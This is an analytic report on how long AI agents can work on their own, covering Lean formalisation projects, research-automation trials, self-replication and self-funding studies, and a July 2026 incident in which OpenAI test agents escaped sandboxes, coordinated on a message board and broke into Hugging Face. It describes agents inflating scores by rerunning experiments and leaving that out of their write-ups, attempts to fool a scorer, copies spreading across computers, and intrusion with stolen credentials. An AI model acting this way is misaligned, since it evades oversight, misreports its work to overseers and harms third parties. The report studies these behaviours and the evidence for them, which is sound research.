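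In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalising steep slopes, which flattened every curve and inflated strong models' 50% horizons. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%. Later that month, METR reviewed its method for other weaknesses, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was about 12 hours.

In one check, if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon would, surprisingly, have fallen to 9 hours. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. In another check, METR left out the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, and the 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks caused most of that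 drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

The task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they look, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would cut those horizons by 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

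By May 2026, METR's task suite could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five of them, and no task is longer than 30 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 to 131 days after METR added Opus 4.6 in February, it would have reached between 55 and 110 hours by early December, but the current tasks could not confirm or refute that.

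None of these problems puts the growth in doubt. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 200 times that of the first GPT-4, and the corrections METR considered would change it by a factor of about two. The corrections matter much more for judging whether a particular model can be trusted with a 10-hour job or a 20-hour one.

More recently, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, tested models with people still involved. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This method measures how much time a better model saves a person, and it can still work when no fixed set of tasks is hard enough to test an unattended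 agent. It doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done alone.

### How long people let agents run

Running time is easier to measure than difficulty because companies can get it from their own records. In Anthropic's early-2026 study, for instance, most Claude Code runs lasted less than a minute.

Running times depend on what people ask for as much as on what the agent can do. Any capable agent can rename a variable in a few seconds, and a better model may finish a task sooner because it makes fewer mistakes. A long run can also mean that the agent is stuck. The study is good evidence that most everyday use of Claude Code in early 2026 was still close to a conversation, with a person returning every minute or so. It provides little evidence of how long an agent could keep working usefully if its operator wanted it to. Better evidence comes from a few projects in which developers set out to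 leave agents working for days.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages.

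Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic quotes one instruction from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, containing 29,511 theorems that the final proof uses.

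The agents often corrected one another. On the third day, one agent pointed out a false claim in another's argument, and the second agent checked the claim, agreed and dropped its planned approach. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. They were worse at judging how long the work would take. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months. The next morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

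This is very little steering for such a large result, but people had helped in two important ways outside the run. First, mathematicians had already published the proof and detailed accounts of it, and the agents followed one of these and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Second, Anthropic had moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. In earlier attempts, the agents had made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. On Prove2Me, an agent could look up which pieces were ready to prove without remembering the whole plan, and the attempt succeeded.

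In November, Anthropic tried again without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours. They used roughly two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked in its own sandbox, and they shared a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

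Nobody steered the agents during this run, but Anthropic had done more of the planning beforehand. It gave the team the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it to prove, along with the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. People had also chosen the hierarchy. The two times are hard to compare because the second team had the list of milestones, a newer model and far more agents.

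Engineers also had to set up suitable computers for the agents. When the agents shared a single computer, more than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. Giving the agents separate virtual machines solved the problem.

Neither project shows that an agent has a time horizon of 11 days, or of the years that people expected to need. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could do them separately. Much of the Fermat proof was like this once the agents had split it into small statements. But deciding how to split it required a consistent plan for the whole proof, and the early attempts had failed at this step. The first run is good evidence that agents can carry out a plan of that size with a suitable record to work from. The second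 is weaker evidence of their ability to make the plan, because the milestones came with the task.

### The enormous theorem

In October, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, set out to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

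The task involved more than translation, because the published proof contained mistakes. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem in a published argument for that theorem, and their formal proof takes another route.

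People were more involved here than in either Fermat run. Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint that Axiom gave them. It is harder to tell how often people intervened, because Axiom's word "directed" could mean anything from setting priorities to working through difficult steps. The project shows how much a company can now do with agents, but it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's of how much agents can do alone. In early November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) added a formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines.

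A proof can be correct and still be a poor basis for further mathematics. Anthropic notes that its first Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib, Lean's main community library, would accept. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that rushing it is more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Buzzard had praised the Fermat proof as robust enough for others to build on, so the warning is about haste rather than the validity of such proofs.

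### Work without a proof checker

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested whether agents could take over its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the job over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

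Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The points a model misses may also be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models had done 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher might make the first mistake, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

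Models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. Even after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a chart cluttered with too much information.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

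No model passed any task, but this is slightly weaker evidence of the agents' limits than it seems. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, every edition of the test will consist of work that agents can't yet do. Still, the remaining tasks are ordinary parts of a researcher's week, and few would take a person 11 days.

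Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

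Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that cut the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have got even this much by copying older methods. Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training did better but still fell short, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

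Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and the transcripts show that they recognised what this would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A person had to read the transcripts to discover that the improvement was not real.

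In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents failed at the same point as in Epoch's tests, when the programs ran and someone had to decide whether the work answered the question.

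### What a reliable check is worth

The Fermat agents may have been no more careful than the research agents, because Lean rejected their errors. For very large projects, a good checker can matter more than a very good agent. Suppose an agent finds a valid proof of a theorem in only half its attempts, but a checker rejects every invalid proof. The agent will need two attempts per theorem on average, so it will finish all 29,511 theorems in about 59,000 attempts. An agent that is right 99% of the time but has no checker will make about 295 errors, and any of them could invalidate the final result because the theorems depend on one another.

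Retrying only works this way if a bad answer keeps failing. An invalid proof will fail in Lean however often an agent submits it. A score from a training run is a weaker check, because it varies by chance. If a useless method gives scores that vary around the old average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above that average. The agents in Owen and Bye's test had a score to work towards, and they reran the experiment until the score went up.

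Many real jobs can't be scored automatically. For example, no program can determine whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. An agent can ask another model to review its work, but in Epoch's November test the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with that preference would approve much of the work it should reject.

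Even in the Fermat project, Lean could confirm only that a proof established the statement an agent had written, not that the statement matched what mathematicians mean. For the final theorem, Anthropic used a program to compare the agents' version with one already in Mathlib. The standard was therefore still a human definition, though only a line long.

### When nobody supplies the check

An agent that had left its operator would have to find such standards for itself. It could check many technical steps by their results, such as whether a server responds, a login works or an account balance goes up, and retry them much as it retries a proof. It would also only need to do work that somebody would pay for, and people pay for plenty of mediocre work that wouldn't satisfy an editor at Epoch.

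Other feedback arrives late or only once. A customer may demand a refund weeks after a job, or a hosting company may close an account without explaining why. An agent can make any number of bad attempts in Lean, but one that has spent its money on a bad plan may have nothing left for another. The next section covers trials in which agents run small businesses, which test this more directly. Misreading a result would also do more harm without human help. Epoch's staff noticed when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setting for a discovery, but an agent working alone might have based its next month's plans on that supposed discovery.

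A group of agents would also have to organise itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results. They have more trouble when they are long-lived, have their own goals and work without a hierarchy. Both Fermat teams had help organising themselves, from Prove2Me in the first run and from the assigned lead in the second.

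*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated groups did worse in all four settings when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. Agents that escaped together might share one aim, and so avoid some of the conflict that comes from serving different users. But they would still have to agree on a leader and a plan, and no one would be there to notice if they lost track of both, as Anthropic noticed its agents had in its early Fermat attempts.

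These weaknesses may not last. If Epoch's October and November tests are comparable, Fable's average rose 17 points from one version to the next on work that has no proof checker. GPT's average did not change.

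## Whether agents can copy themselves and pay for their own running

An agent that runs without its operator has to get a model working, find a computer to run it on, obtain money, and repair whatever breaks. Agents can already do simplified versions of all four jobs, but an independent agent would have to do them together and keep making repairs indefinitely. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of managing each of the first three jobs, and then a 95% chance of getting through any given week. Its chance of still running after a year is about 5% (0.9³ × 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.05). Researchers have mostly tested single jobs over minutes or hours, so the weekly figure is almost unknown.

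### Copying the weights or only the files

An agent can copy itself in two ways. The first, a weights copy, includes the model itself, so it needs powerful hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two H100 processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. Once installed, a weights copy doesn't depend on any AI company.

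A scaffold copy contains the program that runs the loop and a folder of text files with the agent's instructions, its notes and often a description of its personality, but not the model. These files can be small enough to email, and an old laptop can run the program while a provider's computers run the model.

An agent built on Claude or GPT can normally copy only its scaffold, because the companies keep the weights on their own servers. The weights' size would also make them awkward to move. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5,000 gigabytes, and the copy would also need hardware that could run the model.

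A model provider can still close an agent's account, which stops every copy using that account at once, wherever their files are. But the provider has to notice the copies first, and the agent may be able to switch to another provider. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that Irregular, an AI security laboratory, has observed agents switching to a different underlying model without human instruction. If an agent's goals and memories are in its files, a new model can take over the work, although perhaps less competently.

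### What the tests showed up to 2025

METR, then called ARC Evals, made the first systematic attempt to measure these abilities in 2023. It gave four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, twelve tasks ranging from finding a password on a disk to installing a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its first Gemini models on similar "self-proliferation" tasks, each divided into milestones. When an agent got stuck, an expert could choose the best of several actions it proposed, so that the researchers could estimate how much help it needed. The agents failed most of the tasks but passed many of the milestones.

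In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open models had replicated themselves, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine. They counted a trial as a success if the copy worked like the original, ran separately from it and stayed running. In a 2025 follow-up, they reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded, some with as few as 14 billion parameters.

These results were real but narrower than they sounded. The researchers gave each agent its weights, its tools and access to a machine, so the agent only had to copy some files, start a program and fix any errors. Air and colleagues make the same point about a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the 2025 work, which succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target. The results are good evidence that agents can get a model running, but the experiments did not test whether agents can find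 a computer or pay for one.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) has 20 groups of tasks that test whether a model can obtain weights, get computing power and money, install a copy, and keep access to the machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but a task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds 7% of the time on a task has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). That may be enough for a task an agent can retry unnoticed, but not for a bank's identity check that locks it out after the second failure.

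The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, including tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. All the tasks were simplified, and the Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

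Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated it "speculative". They judged that the Fudan and RepliBench results conflicted, and that neither had tested sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles. The conflict seems less serious than their rating suggests, because an agent can be good at installing a model it has been given but bad at obtaining everything else it needs. They also stopped collecting studies in August 2025, before anyone had shown the whole sequence of breaking into a machine, copying the model there and starting again.

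### The results of 2026

Air and colleagues tested that sequence in May 2026. They told each agent to take over another computer on a closed network, install a model and scaffold there, and get the new copy to answer requests, then gave it no help. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the computer | Copied the weights | Copy answered requests |
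|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models could take over these targets from the start, so all their improvement came in the later stages, which the UK Institute had found hardest in 2025. Opus 4.5 often started the copy's software but couldn't get a response from it, while Opus 4.6 usually could. Over about the same period, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19% to 7% and for GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%, but for Opus 4.6 only to about 72%.

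The 81% is also easy to misread because Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy its own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A successful run therefore left behind a weaker agent, whose own success rate on this test was 19%.

The open models could copy themselves in full. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread through computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the researchers ended the chain there. The researchers had rented all the computers, fitted them with suitable processors, given each one a single easy weakness and left off the defences a real company would have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they didn't test.

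Other work reached a similar result on less powerful hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes agents that spread through a varied test network using a model small enough to run on one processor, with a scaffold that supplied memory, guidance and coordination between copies. Casanova-Mazet, one of the outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trajectory was what was new in Palisade's study. That seems right, because the targets were too easy for the percentages to mean much by themselves, but they were equally easy for each generation of Claude, so the generations can still be compared.

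#### Household devices

In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to spread, but they made mistakes when combining them.

The full test used eight cloud computers set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials, according to Nolan. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. The researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

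Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, objected that the test software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open. All of this is true, so the four-in-five figure is an upper bound. His objection is weaker against the narrower finding that models can now install themselves on unfamiliar hardware, because leaving the machines open did not make installation easier.

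Hardware is a bigger problem for such an agent. The researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each, split a 26-billion-parameter model across them and got 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need eight and a half minutes to write a 200-token tool request and about 14 hours to write a hundred of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that Kimwolf, a criminal network that infected more than two million devices, had roughly the computing power of 40 H100s. That would be enough to run about 20 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but splitting a model between homes would waste much of it.

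Models that fit easily on cheap devices are much less reliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights at home and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

#### What companies do with the results

AI companies once treated replication as a reason to tighten their safeguards. In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, replication triggered stronger protection. Air and colleagues recount that the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a release. One defense of these changes is that copying is only one of the four jobs. But the companies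 made them while test scores were rising, and both are now under less pressure to find out how agents are doing on the other three.

### Whether an agent could earn its keep

An agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't pay for them, but the owners can remove it. Renting computers gives it a more stable place to run, for a monthly fee. At the prices above, running Qwen3.6-27B continuously costs roughly $730 to $1,460 a month, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B costs $3,650 to $5,840.

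The best-known trial of an agent in business is Project Vend. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and people carried the boxes. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

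A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Newer Claude models had better tools for tracking customers and stock, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Much of the improvement seems to have come from these routine procedures, which people designed. The agent was still easy to mislead, and at one point it was ready to accept a forward contract for onions, which American law has banned since 1958.

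Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business, so the trial can be repeated many times. In the first version, from early 2025, the agent started with $500 and paid a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more on average than the one person who tried it, but every model failed in some runs. In one, the agent concluded that the business had closed, mistook the continuing daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

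Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and again starts the agent with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro had made roughly $5,500. Some of Opus 4.6's methods, such as promising a refund and not sending it, would not have worked for long with real customers.

Opus 4.6's gain comes to about $625 a month, which is less than the cheapest rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison is rough, because the simulation has its own charges, and a real agent could run more than one business or rent a processor for only part of the day. Stronger models have also come out since. But the comparison also sets one model's earnings against another's rent. Opus 4.6 can't run on a rented A100, and Qwen3.6-27B, which can, would probably be worse at business. An agent that pays Anthropic for access to Opus instead would earn more,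 but Anthropic could turn it off.

None of these trials tested whether an agent could open and keep a bank account, because people had set up the accounts. An agent doesn't need a bank account to hold cryptocurrency. In December 2025, Alibaba-linked researchers described an experimental agent that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining turns computing power into money without any customers, but on a rented general-purpose processor it usually earns less than the rent, so it is mainly profitable when someone else pays for the computing.

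### OpenClaw and "personality self-replicators"

Many people now keep an agent running on their own machine all day. The program OpenClaw made this common. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it as Clawdbot in late 2025 and renamed it after it became popular in January 2026. Users give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It keeps its memory and a description of its character in plain text files, and a timer regularly prompts it to check for tasks. It can use a paid model hosted elsewhere or an open one on the same computer.

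OpenClaw agents also got a social network, Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht opened in January. Some of their posts about escaping human control drew a lot of attention, although people could easily have prompted the agents to write them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored OpenClaw agents as they used the site and tentatively concluded that using it may not have made them less safe.

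In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a post attacking his character. Outsiders couldn't tell who was running it. Somebody was paying for the agent, so it wasn't sustaining itself, but that made no practical difference to Shambaugh, because he had no one to ask to switch it off.

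Agents like this led some writers on AI safety to worry about "personality self-replicators", agents that copy their files to another machine and get access to a model there, so that the copy can do the same. Such an agent would not need to steal a company's weights. If some copies changed their files in ways that helped them spread, those versions would become more common, whether or not any model had a goal of its own.

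People who take this possibility seriously disagree about how soon it will matter. One early participant feared that such agents could get out of control within weeks, then conceded that they weren't autonomous enough. Another put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start. This participant argued that open models were still bad at long tasks, so a capable replicator would have to rent a model from one of a handful of companies, which could cut it off. But no single company can stop an agent that can switch providers or fall back on an open model.

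There is less reason for calm now than when the argument took place, because in Palisade's test an open model that runs on one processor did as well as GPT-5.4. But the same progress makes scaffold copies less attractive to an agent whose goal is to keep running, since a copy of the weights can run without a provider. Scaffold copies are probably the more immediate danger because they take so few resources to make, but they are also easier to shut down.

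### The weakest part

In mid-2025, agents were weak at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The best models can now install a copy fairly routinely, at least on undefended machines. It is still doubtful whether an agent that runs on its own weights could pay for its own running, though less so for one that rents a strong model.

Of the four jobs, agents are now weakest at keeping the system going, which also has the least evidence. The longest chain in Palisade's study lasted under three hours. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, found that retaining context and making decisions among several agents were significant obstacles to lasting replication. Air and colleagues traced typical failures late in a run to full context windows and file transfers that timed out, which are small problems when a person is there to restart things. Liu and colleagues have added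 a scenario in which an agent is repeatedly threatened with termination, which is closer to what an agent would face on its own.

Simple fixes may remove some of the difficulty. When small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, Nolan reports. But the notes helped with a problem that was much the same for each copy, whereas a hosting company changing its terms or a customer disputing a payment is a new problem each time.

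### A test of all four jobs together

A proper test would last about three months. Researchers would give an agent a rented server, an open model that fits on it and enough money for the first month. The agent would have to earn the rest of its running costs from customers who know they are dealing with an AI, and open its own accounts under rules agreed with the companies involved. The researchers would keep an off switch and a hard limit on spending, and would record every time a person had to step in.

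The experiment should include ordinary problems at times the agent can't predict, such as a server failure, an expired payment card, a rent increase and a supplier closing the agent's account. A second group of agents would rent a leading model instead of running their own, and the provider would cut them off partway through. This would show how much such an agent loses when it has to fall back on an open model. The argument about personality self-replicators depends on the size of that loss.

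Tests of whether agents can take over other people's computers have to stay in a closed network, but they could give defenders weeks instead of hours to try to find and remove the copies. Uuk and colleagues point out that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence on theft will always be weaker than the evidence on rental. Nothing prevents the three-month rental test, which would cost perhaps $2,200 to $4,400 per agent in computing at the A100 prices above. If most agents were still solvent and running at the end without help, that would show that agents can already sustain themselves. If they all failed within two weeks, the next question would be whether they ran out of money or stopped noticing that something had broken.

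## What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for more than a week. OpenAI published its full account on August 26. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports what they found in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

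### Warning signs from May to July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, and in many exercises they had no internet access and were not allowed to communicate with each other. But they could install software from an internal package store that many sandboxes shared.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe the early signs. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept trying for a long time and attacked the package store, without success. On May 12, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used the store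 to reach the internet.

People at OpenAI noticed some of this. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store, and an alert the next day led security staff to a run of the same test that later produced the break-in. The staff found that agents were using the store as a message board, but OpenAI says the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen the message board twice.

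### An impossible task and a message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It left off many of the safeguards its customers' agents have because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

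Many of the tasks have no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that the intended weakness can't be exploited in 30% to 40% of them. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to the board, although stuck agents also run longer and so have more time to find it.

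On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. These were probably no more than 6% of the agents OpenAI had started, so most never found the messages.

Within four hours, the agents could work out the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent the next several days looking for ways to fool or alter the check they expected.

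### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. This agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], then sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

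This agent sent only about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active, and other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) therefore overstates the agent's role a little by calling it the "new boss" of a sprawling hierarchy.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from touching something, or VETO to block a plan. One agent found that it could send email and asked the board whether to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent obeyed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* had asked whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. In this one case they held back, although they were willing to use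 other people's credentials. At other times the rules were close to useless. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

The ExploitGym agents built their own structure in a few days, whereas people gave the Fermat teams theirs. This is new and important evidence about how groups of agents might organise themselves. It is less clear how well the structure worked, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

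### The break-in and its discovery

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, agents began extracting private files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. In total, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private data. About 700 agents took part.

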